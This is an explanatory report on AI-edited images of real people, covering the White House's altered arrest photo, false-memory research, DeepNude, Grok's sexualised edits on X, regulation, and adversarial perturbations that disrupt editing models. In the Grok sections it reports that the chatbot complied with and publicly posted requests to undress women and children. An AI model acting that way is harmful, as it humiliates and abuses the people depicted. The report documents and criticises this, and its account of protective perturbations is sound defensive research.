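Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted the original photograph on X at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, according to The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check. The original shows Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. The White House posted its altered version 33 minutes later, with a caption that called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". Vice President JD Vance reposted it, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the altered picture as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of editing.

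The Associated Press compared the backgrounds. The badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong hangs in the same position in both pictures, and the same lights shine through a curtain to the left of her head. Both versions therefore show the same moment of the arrest, so at least one of them must have been edited.

The match doesn't show which picture was altered, but other evidence does. Her attorney, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest and said she was calm. Her husband filmed agents handcuffing her and leading her to a vehicle. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that she never appears to cry in more than seven minutes of video. One agent, who was also filming, told her, "We don't want to create a false narrative." The digital-rights group EFF quotes a New York Times test using the detection system Resemble.AI, which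 classified Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's.

PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) cites the Guardian's observation that her skin also looks darker in the White House version. EFF considers this deliberate and argues that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin would be to reinforce racial stereotypes. It recalls Time magazine's 1994 cover, which used an artificially darkened photograph of O.J. Simpson.

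That may be right, but the picture can't show intent. Current editors often redraw the whole photograph and change features the user didn't mention, so a request for tears alone might have darkened her skin. One could test this by running that request many times on Noem's original and measuring the skin tone in the results. An accidental change would affect viewers in the same way, though, and the White House could have compared the two versions before posting.

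### The tool is unknown

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that it wasn't clear how the picture had been altered, but that AI had likely been used. The New York Times made nearly identical pictures by giving Noem's original to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Widely available tools could therefore have made the edit, but the test doesn't show which tool was used. StarGAN can also change a neutral expression to a sad one, but no evidence connects it with this picture.

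For a few hours, there seemed to be an answer. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) originally reported that Google's tools had made the edit. Its evidence came from SynthID, a system that puts an invisible watermark into pictures made with Google's AI, which users can look for by asking Gemini. The reporters later repeated the check and described the results in The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026):

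| Check | Gemini's answer about the White House picture |
|---|---|
| First | Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it |
| Second | It was an authentic photograph |
| Third | SynthID showed that it was not made with Google's AI |

The second answer described Levy Armstrong as stoic and didn't mention SynthID, so Gemini may not have run the check. The first and third answers cited SynthID but contradicted each other, so either the first check found a watermark that wasn't there or the third missed one. Google said its staff couldn't reproduce the first result but didn't explain the discrepancy.

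It is also unclear who made the edit. The Intercept reported that image search tools found no copy earlier than the one on the White House account, but somebody could have sent the edited image to the White House privately.

### A false face in a real scene

Two days before the arrest, President Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself holding an American flag in Greenland, with Vance and the secretary of state beside him. A reader who doubts that picture can check whether the three men made the trip. The same check works badly on the arrest photograph because the facts a reader would normally look up are true. Levy Armstrong is a real person, agents arrested her that day, and the attorney general had announced the arrest.

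Suppose a reader considers three equally likely possibilities: the picture is authentic, somebody invented the whole scene, or somebody changed only the woman's face. If news reports of the arrest rule out an invented scene, the probability of each of the other two rises from one third to one half. But many readers won't think of the third possibility. They start with an even chance that the picture is authentic, and the same reports make them certain of it, although the reports contain no information about her face.

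Good editing makes this problem worse because it preserves the person, the clothing and the background, which are the details that make the picture easy to confirm. Disproving the tears requires a record of her face at that moment. In this case there were two, Noem's post and the husband's video. EFF notes that without Noem's earlier post, the public might never have learned what the arrest really looked like, and argues that this is a reason to protect the right to record law enforcement.

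A photograph that Trump posted in September 2026, of himself with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, during Xi's arrival in the United States, misleads in a different way. According to gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), analysts concluded that the picture had been edited, apparently to replace an official with Harp, a Trump aide.

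Other accounts describe the change differently. Abravanel (2026), in *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo*, says the woman is Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, edited to look younger and to resemble Harp. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* adds that both first ladies appear to be missing.

If Abravanel is right, the picture may contain an age edit so strong that it made one person look like another. That could be an accident, since an editing tool can change faces when a user only wants a sharper picture. The missing first ladies are harder to explain as an accident. None of these accounts shows what instruction anyone gave, and gen-ai.news reported that the White House had offered no detailed explanation.

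Whatever its cause, the September edit changed who seemed to be present, and outsiders can check who was there. Press photographers attended, and Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, compares Trump's picture with one from the news agency AFP and points out several differences. Attendance at a state visit also leaves other records, whereas a person's expression during an arrest usually leaves no other record unless somebody was filming.

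### What an edited picture does to memory

Even people who have seen the original photograph may later remember the edited version. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the United States, aged 20 to 73. The participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then viewed a second set, which differed between four groups of about 50. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw the set after the researchers had edited 12 of the photographs with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools. The other two groups saw five-second videos made by an AI tool, one group from the unedited set and the other from the edited set.

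Finally, everyone answered one question about each *original* photograph, such as whether the bride had been smiling. A version of the picture with the important detail covered showed which photograph the question was about. Participants could agree, disagree or say that they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. These are the averages for the 12 photographs that had an edited version:

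| Second set | False memories | Correct answers | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited photographs | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

People who had seen edited photographs had about 1.7 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals twice, and videos of the edited photographs raised this to 2.05 times. The groups didn't differ significantly on the 12 unedited photographs, so the edits probably caused the extra false memories.

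The effect is real but smaller than the ratios make it seem. People make mistakes about photographs anyway. The control group had 2.27 false memories, and the edited stills added 1.5, or one for every eight edited pictures.

In the experiment, only the group that saw videos of edited photographs was significantly more confident in its false memories than the control group. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, October 2026), apparently describing the same experiment, reported that people who saw altered images were overly confident. The experiment doesn't establish this for still pictures like the one of Levy Armstrong.

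Edits to people raised false memories from 19% of answers in the control group to 42%, while edits to objects raised them from 16% to 21%. But the paper describes only three edits to people, which changed a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity and the gender of someone in a group. It doesn't report a separate result for the changed expression, the edit most similar to the one in the arrest photograph.

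Neither distrust of media and institutions nor familiarity with AI filters was significantly related to the number of false memories. Younger people had slightly more, about 0.3 for every ten years younger they were.

The experiment best fits people who saw Noem's post and then, half an hour later, the White House's. Those who saw only the edited picture had a false belief rather than a distorted memory of the original, and a correction might or might not change that belief more easily. The participants also took the test within minutes, so the results don't show how long such false memories last.

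It is also uncertain how much a picture's realism matters. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports on a University College Cork experiment in which nearly 440 people watched film clips with AI-altered casts. About half formed false memories of the films. But in what appears to be the same experiment, written descriptions of the invented films worked just as well, according to TweakTown's *Scientists prove they can implant false memories into people with AI-generated deepfakes*. *Synthetic Human Memories* had no group that only read about the changes, so it can't show whether a sentence saying that the bride looked sad would have had the same effect.

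Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) found in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* that people were more susceptible to false headlines when a realistic image seemed to provide strong evidence for them. Tears are strong evidence that someone is upset, but hardly any evidence that she organised a riot. The result therefore suggests that the White House picture made its false account of her behaviour more believable, but gives less reason to think it did the same for the accusation in the caption.

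### Would people notice?

CBS News reports that many X users commented that the White House picture looked manipulated. Noem's original was already public, so anyone could have compared the two, and the comments therefore don't show that people can detect such an edit by eye. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, believes most viewers can't tell whether what they are watching is fake. His opinion comes from experience with videos of immigration raids and protests, not from a test with edited faces.

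The memory experiment doesn't settle the question either, because Pataranutaporn and colleagues told participants that the second set consisted of "filtered" versions but never asked them to find the changes. The people who judged Fader Networks' edited faces in 2017 took most of the smile edits for fakes, but the failures of such an early model are weak evidence about the editing tools of 2026.

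A useful test would show each person one picture, either edited or untouched, without the other version for comparison. It would also have to count how often people call untouched pictures fake. If people called 70% of the edited faces fake but also 60% of the untouched ones, they would be right only 55% of the time with equal numbers of each. Judged by the 70% alone, they would seem good at noticing edits, though they would be doing little better than guessing.

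### Effects on the prosecution

Levy Armstrong was facing federal charges when the White House posted the picture, and Kushner told CBS News that it prejudiced potential jurors. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney with no reported role in the case, told The Intercept that the edit made her look weak and scared, which some people might interpret as guilt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues raise a related concern that witnesses might see an altered picture online and later testify to details from it.

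The picture could also help her defence. Most federal courts bar prosecutors from making statements outside court that could prejudice jurors, and the New York Times suggested that her lawyers could accuse the administration of doing so. Kushner soon cited the picture in a court filing as a sign of "nakedly obvious bad faith", according to The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, doubted it would lead a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful sanction, and he thought the prosecution itself was the greater outrage.

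### The meme defence

When CBS News asked whether the photograph had been altered, the White House press office replied with a link to a post by deputy communications director Kaelan Dorr that read, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." The Daily Herald reports that Abigail Jackson, a White House spokeswoman, mocked people who asked about the alteration by imitating their question in randomly mixed capitals. Neither official claimed that the picture was genuine.

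Trump had used a similar defence in May 2025, when he dismissed criticism of AI images of himself, including one as the pope, by calling them jokes, according to Northeastern University's *Trump calls his AI pope image a ‘joke’* (2025). Communications experts disagreed with him, but hardly anyone could have mistaken the pope image for news. The arrest photograph contained nothing absurd to mark it as a joke, and its caption described a real arrest.

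The fullest defence in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) came from Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant. He said people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the picture as a meme at once. Older people might not, but because it looks real, they would ask their children or grandchildren about it. He also thought angry reactions were useful because they help a post spread.

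Henry accepts that some viewers will mistake the picture for a real photograph, and he assumes they will ask someone who knows better. Those who see no reason to ask will go on believing that she cried. This may not matter much to a political campaign that wants attention, but the White House was also announcing an arrest by the government it runs.

David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to present it as humour and avoid criticism for manipulated media. He found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the administration's earlier cartoons. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, objected that people should be able to rely on a government for accurate information. Farid told CBS News that each such post makes it harder to trust later ones, including genuine ones.

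The memory experiment suggests that edited pictures can distort memory even in people who understand the joke. Every participant knew that the second set had been through a filter, and a label described the pictures as AI-enhanced. Many still remembered details from the edited versions as part of the originals. The label didn't say what had changed, and no group saw the edited pictures without it, so a clear statement that Levy Armstrong hadn't cried might work better. The White House provided neither a label nor such a statement. The only label on its post was a Community Note, a correction written by X users, which called the picture "digitally altered", PetaPixel reports.

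## Sexualised edits of real people: DeepNude and Grok

A clear statement that Levy Armstrong hadn't cried could correct a false belief about her arrest. Sexualised edits are harder to put right, because they can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake. DeepNude, an app that became notorious in June 2019, made only one kind of sexualised edit, and only to pictures of women. In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X made a much wider range of these edits with Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that posted the results publicly.

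### DeepNude

*This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (Cole, 26 June 2019) described a program that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nude images of them. Its anonymous developer said the idea came from old comic-book advertisements for X-Ray Spex, toy glasses that supposedly let the wearer see through clothes.

DeepNude kept the woman in a photograph recognisable but invented her naked body, because the photograph contained no record of what was under her clothes. According to *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*, it used pix2pix, a GAN that translates one kind of image into another. A generator of this type learns to draw the bodies in its training pictures, which would explain why the program added female genitals when Cole's site, Motherboard, tried a photograph of a man.

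The free version put a watermark over its pictures. The $50 version stamped "Fake" in a corner, where users could easily crop it out.

The developer withdrew the app within about a day of the article. In the announcement, quoted in the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, the developer explained that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". Digit.fyi reports that Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign against non-consensual intimate images, replied that this made no sense because predatory use was the intended use. She was right, since DeepNude did nothing else. Katelyn Bowden, who founded a group campaigning against "revenge porn", told Motherboard that anyone could now become a victim of it without having taken a nude photograph.

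It's unclear how many people used it. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI* reports more than 500,000 downloads, but that may be a misreading of the developer's warning about what would happen "if 500,000 people use it".

The withdrawal stopped sales, but copies remained in circulation, as campaigners warned in AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). Poynter (2019) reported in July that the code was still available on a popular hosting site. It also described how Rose, a 27-year-old in Singapore, found a photograph of herself on a sex forum, edited to make her look naked. Other developers built similar tools. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, cite a 2025 study by Gibson and colleagues of 20 popular undressing websites, many of which targeted women.

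### Grok on X

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, address Grok and ask for an edit such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the edited picture in the same public conversation. Users soon flooded its account with requests to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, at first joined in by reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

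X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. Five days later it announced technical restrictions meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that X also blocked the feature in places where such edits are illegal.

After these changes, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's own website.

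### How many pictures?

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many sexualised pictures Grok posted before the restrictions. The Times published its estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 11 days from 29 December |
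| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The shares look far apart mainly because they count different things. For women alone, CCDH's estimate was almost two million, close to the newspaper's.

CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to all 4.6 million. With a sample this large, random error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images.

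The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 sexualised images over 11 days probably showed children. Random error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category differs from the legal one.

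Classification mistakes could affect CCDH's estimate more than random error. CCDH also didn't assess consent, so its total probably includes some pictures that people requested of themselves. The estimate is of sexualised images, and the number of victims could be quite different.

### After the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues collected their data between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had announced its restrictions. X had refused their request for official research access, so they used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and save the latest conversations. This gave them about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041.

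An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had apparently asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those, the figure is 2.94%.

CCDH counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person, so the difference between CCDH's 65% and this 3% doesn't show that the restrictions almost worked. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Their data do show that Grok was still making such pictures more than a month after X announced measures to prevent them.

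About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, and 86% of the conversations targeted a single person. The researchers used an AI model to sort the targets by role, and it classed 25% as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. These labels are unreliable, because the model was right in only 52% of the cases that people checked, and it often confused private individuals with content creators. Even so, many of the targets were clearly not famous.

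Politicians made up about 5% of the targets. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) studied this group separately in *Targeted and Ignored*, searching 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight women, or about one in 35, had manipulated sexual pictures of them online at the time. Many of the others appeared on pages that placed an undressing tool next to their biography or portrait, or in search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. A search by name would also miss pictures posted without one, so more than eight women could have been depicted.

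### What had changed since DeepNude

| | DeepNude, 2019 | Grok on X, around New Year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Separate download | Built into X |
| Price | Free with a watermark, or $50 | No payment needed until 9 January |
| Skill | One click | One sentence |
| Edits | Nudity, on pictures of women | Clothing, pose, body and setting, on pictures of anyone |
| Photograph | The user had to supply it | Often already in the conversation |
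| Publication | A separate step | An automatic public reply |

The skill required changed least between DeepNude and Grok, because DeepNude already needed almost none. The price fell, though DeepNude also had a free version in 2019. The range of possible edits and the way they were published changed more.

An editor that takes instructions in ordinary language can make many small changes that add up to a sexual picture. Fontana and colleagues found that 60% of the confirmed conversations involved more revealing clothing and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Three quarters combined at least two kinds of change. Every use of DeepNude was the same, but a request to change someone's outfit may be harmless or abusive depending on the photograph and the result, so a filter that checks only for sexual words will miss much of the abuse.

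Fontana and colleagues write that someone who wanted such a picture used to need a tool, a photograph of the target, a private place to generate the result and a separate place to publish it. Grok on X combined all four in one public post, which anyone following the conversation could see, including the target and people who knew her. A DeepNude user, by contrast, might make a picture and never show it to anybody.

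Public posting also let researchers sample Grok's replies and estimate how many were abusive. None of these estimates include Grok's private use, and nobody knows how many pictures people made that way or with DeepNude.

### Why a better likeness does more harm

Identity preservation makes ordinary edits useful, but in a sexualised edit it attaches an invented body to a real person. If the software changed a woman's face into a stranger's, the nude picture would not show any particular person. The more it keeps of her face, her living room and the friend standing next to her, the more likely other people are to recognise her.

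A developer therefore can't protect people by making an editor worse at faces without also ruining harmless edits. The developer has to refuse particular edits, which means working out what a request would do to a particular photograph.

On X, viewers could identify a woman even if Grok got her face slightly wrong, because the edited picture could appear under the original photograph she had posted and next to her name. A face-recognition score doesn't measure this, because it is based only on the faces.

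Readers could see that Grok's picture was artificial because the request was in the same conversation. A note saying so might help someone looking at the White House's arrest photograph, but here it would add almost nothing. Fontana and colleagues cite McGlynn and colleagues (2021), who interviewed 75 people about sexual images made or shared without consent and found isolation and damaged relationships as well as immediate distress. The interviews took place years before Grok's image editing, so they are indirect evidence about AI edits. But a victim's isolation doesn't depend on whether her colleagues believe the picture, and it may be enough that they have seen it.

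### Investigations without a ruling

Ofcom, the British media regulator, began investigating X in January 2026. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that by mid-October Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. X had by then improved its age checks for pornography, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised pictures even when users said the people in them hadn't consented.

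The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that X mentioned Grok as a risk in none of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, other platforms could also leave their chatbots out of their reports.

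Nearly a year after the episode, neither investigation had produced a ruling on Grok's pictures. Clubic reports that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market listing.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. This includes "digital forgeries", which are pictures that were made or altered with software and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

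In England and Wales, sharing an intimate picture of someone without their consent is a crime, even if it only appears to show them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create or request such a picture of an adult. A user who asks a chatbot for one can therefore commit a crime without publishing anything. In December 2025, the government promised to outlaw making and supplying undressing tools. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

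According to Shultz and colleagues, British rules now also require removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. The EU has acted against the tools instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one for intimate material without consent and one for child sexual abuse material. They have applied since 2 December 2026. For realistic intimate pictures of adults, the first prohibition works like this:

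| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company offers a tool intended for such pictures, without the depicted people's consent | Yes |
| A company offers a general editor that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, without adequate safeguards | Yes |
| A company offers a general editor with adequate safeguards | No |
| A business deliberately uses a lawful editor to make them | Yes, to the business using it |
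| An editor produces one by accident | No, for the user |
| The picture doesn't show an identifiable person | No |
| The person is partly undressed, but no intimate parts or sexual activity are visible | No |

DeepNude would fall under the first row, and Grok as it worked around New Year would very probably have fallen under the second. The last row is surprising because the request most closely associated with the Grok episode, to put a woman in a bikini, may produce a picture outside the EU's ban, depending on how much the bikini covers. The restrictions that X announced on 14 January were broader than the ban in this respect. So is English law, which counts someone covered only by underwear as being in an intimate state.

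The table doesn't show that the ban on use applies only to "deployers". The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone at home who edits a photograph to undress a colleague will usually be subject to national criminal law instead.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, a national regulator said in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that the division of enforcement work was still undecided. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, Benton (2026) reports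 in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*.

The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites are small and operate from abroad, so fines may not reach them. Shultz and colleagues want duties for the businesses these sites depend on, such as payment providers, hosts and app stores. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, calls the prohibitions rushed, argues that the AI Act already had a proper procedure for adding them, and notes that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

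### Satire and lawful edits

The EU regulation acknowledges that its ban restricts freedom of expression, and defends it as narrow. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or anything the person depicted has agreed to. A satirist can still draw a president naked, but can't use AI to make a realistic nude photograph of one. That seems a small loss, because realism adds humiliation but rarely a political point. The US offence differs in having an exception for matters of public concern when the picture shows an adult.

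A more practical worry is that companies will make their image editors refuse lawful requests. Clothing shops use AI to show customers how a swimsuit would look on them, and doctors use anatomical simulations. The regulation names both uses as lawful, provided the person consents if intimate parts are visible. It also requires only that safeguards be "reasonable and adequate". But a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover has good reason to refuse anything doubtful, so whether these provisions are enough to protect lawful uses will depend on the guidelines.

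### Mistaken removal

Before the Take It Down Act passed, EFF argued that the bill's 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful pictures without checking them, and that the bill had too few safeguards against bad-faith requests. The Act does give platforms a reason to delete too much, because it protects them if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, but they risk a penalty if they leave an unlawful one up too long.

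Fontana and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how often automatic removal would go wrong. Of the 2,643 conversations their AI model flagged, the human reviewer rejected 1,117, or 42%. A platform that deleted everything the model flagged would have caught nearly all the abuse but also removed more than a thousand pictures that didn't qualify. Human review would prevent many of these mistakes, but when three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

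Failure to remove pictures is also well documented. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Qiwei and colleagues, who reported images on X as non-consensual nudity and saw none removed in three weeks. When they reported images for copyright infringement, X removed them quickly. The best argument for a deadline is that X could act fast when it had a strong legal reason to. A quick appeal process for people whose lawful pictures are removed would answer much of EFF's objection without slowing removals.

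Removing pictures may do little to reduce the supply of new ones. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), whom Fontana and colleagues also cite, found that a new US regulation hadn't reduced activity on three forums where people make these images. Their study appeared before the 48-hour duty took effect, though, so it doesn't test that part of the law.

### Toolmakers and users

X said in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which puts the responsibility on users. This view has some merit, because a person chose each photograph and typed each request, and a fairly small group caused much of the harm. In the sample of Fontana and colleagues, 839 users accounted for the 1,526 confirmed cases, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

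If X had banned each of these users immediately after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, provided nobody opened a new account. The true share could be higher, because the sample contains only some of each user's requests. But the first case from each of the 839 users would still have been published, and the ban would have come too late for the woman in that picture.

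The company can act before publication, and for every user at once. Grok's own account also published the pictures, so the company did more than supply a tool. Vergnolle cites reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms at Grok had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. If those figures are right, it's hard to blame users alone for what followed.

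For a general-purpose editor, the EU's rule divides responsibility sensibly. The company must take adequate precautions and correct misuse it learns about, and a business that deliberately gets around those precautions is responsible for what it makes. This works best when the company keeps control of the model, as with Grok. Once people have their own copies, as happened with DeepNude's code in 2019, the developer can no longer add safeguards to them.

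## Protecting photographs and detecting edits

When the company behind an editing model doesn't prevent abuse, or no longer controls the model, other people have to act. Whoever publishes a photograph can alter it beforehand so that editing models fail on it. Viewers and platforms can run software that checks for signs of editing, and the makers of cameras and editing tools can attach information about a picture's origin.

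### Breaking the edit in advance

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, adapted adversarial examples, which fool classifiers, to make an editor draw a broken picture. They added a faint pattern, or *perturbation*, to a photograph before anyone edited it, and chose the pattern η that would change the edit the most:

$$\max_{\eta}\; L\big(G(x+\eta,\,c),\; G(x,\,c)\big) \qquad \text{with } |\eta_i| \le 0.05 \text{ for every pixel value}$$

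Here G is the editor, x the photograph and c the target label. L is the average squared difference between the edit of the altered photograph and the edit of the original. StarGAN's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the limit of 0.05 lets each value change by at most about 6 of the 255 brightness levels, which people can hardly see.

One version of the method works like this:

1. The program edits the original photograph and keeps the result for comparison.
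2. It adds a random pattern within the limit to the photograph and edits that version too.
3. For every pixel value, it works out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would push the two edits further apart.
4. It moves each value by 0.01 in that direction and cuts back any total change above 0.05.
5. It repeats the last two steps until it has taken 20 steps.

Ruiz and colleagues counted a perturbation as successful if L reached 0.05, because distortions at that level were very noticeable. That is a typical pixel error of √0.05 ≈ 0.22, or about 29 brightness levels. They also tried a faster method that takes a single large step.

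| Model and pictures | Limit on the change | Edits broken, one step | Edits broken, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, faces | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD (a successor to pix2pix), street scenes | 0.05 | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, horses and zebras | 0.05 | 21% | 100% |
| GANimation, faces | 0.05 | 0% | 30.4% |
| GANimation, faces | 0.10 | 1.5% | 83.7% |

StarGAN was disrupted the most by far. With 20 steps, its average squared difference was 1.48, nearly 30 times the threshold. GANimation was disrupted less, probably because it copies many pixels directly from the photograph, so a perturbation can damage only the parts it redraws.

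The person protecting a photograph usually doesn't know which edit somebody will request. A perturbation designed for one facial movement broke only 45.7% of GANimation edits that requested a different one. When Ruiz and colleagues switched to another movement at every step of the optimisation, the figure rose to 75.6%, even higher than the 68.7% they got when they knew the requested movement in advance.

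They also tried the opposite, a perturbation that makes the editor return the photograph unchanged. In their test, it reduced the average squared difference between photograph and output from 0.0215 to less than 0.0001. For sexualised edits, this would be much better than a visibly damaged picture. Viewers can see that a damaged picture is fake, but they may still recognise the woman in it.

The maker of an editing tool can train its model to withstand perturbations. When Ruiz and colleagues did this with StarGAN, the strongest perturbations still broke about 88% of edits. But in all these tests, they had the editing model's weights and could calculate exactly how each pixel affected the output. Someone who wants to protect a photograph from a company's private model doesn't have that information.

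### Why one model's protection may fail on another

A perturbation works because thousands of tiny changes all push the output in the same direction. A simplified editor shows how much depends on this. Suppose the damage is just a weighted sum of the changes to the 49,152 values in a small photograph, and every weight $w_i$ is either +1 or −1:

$$\text{damage} = \sum_i w_i\,\eta_i$$

The best perturbation gives each change the same sign as its weight, so every term is 0.05 and the total is about 2,458. On another editor with unrelated weights, about half of the terms are negative and mostly cancel the positive ones, so the total is typically about 0.05 × √49,152, or 11, in size. Real editors aren't this simple, and two models trained on similar faces probably share some weaknesses, so a perturbation made for one may partly work on the other.

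Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CMUA-Watermark*, looked for one pattern that would protect any face against four editors. They call it a watermark, although it carries no message. The editors were StarGAN; AttGAN; AGGAN, which limits its changes with a mask; and HiSD, which added glasses in their tests. They calculated the pattern from only 128 faces and tested it on the 19,962 photographs in CelebA's test set.

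A pattern that damaged one editor's output often did nothing to another's. The researchers therefore averaged the perturbations from different faces and models, and ran an automatic search for the step size to use with each editor. They measured damage only where the edit had strongly changed the photograph, because a ruined pair of glasses would hardly affect the average over a whole picture.

| Method | StarGAN | AGGAN | AttGAN | HiSD |
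|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 84.5% | 99.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| With averaging only | 27% | 92% | 82.5% | 0% |
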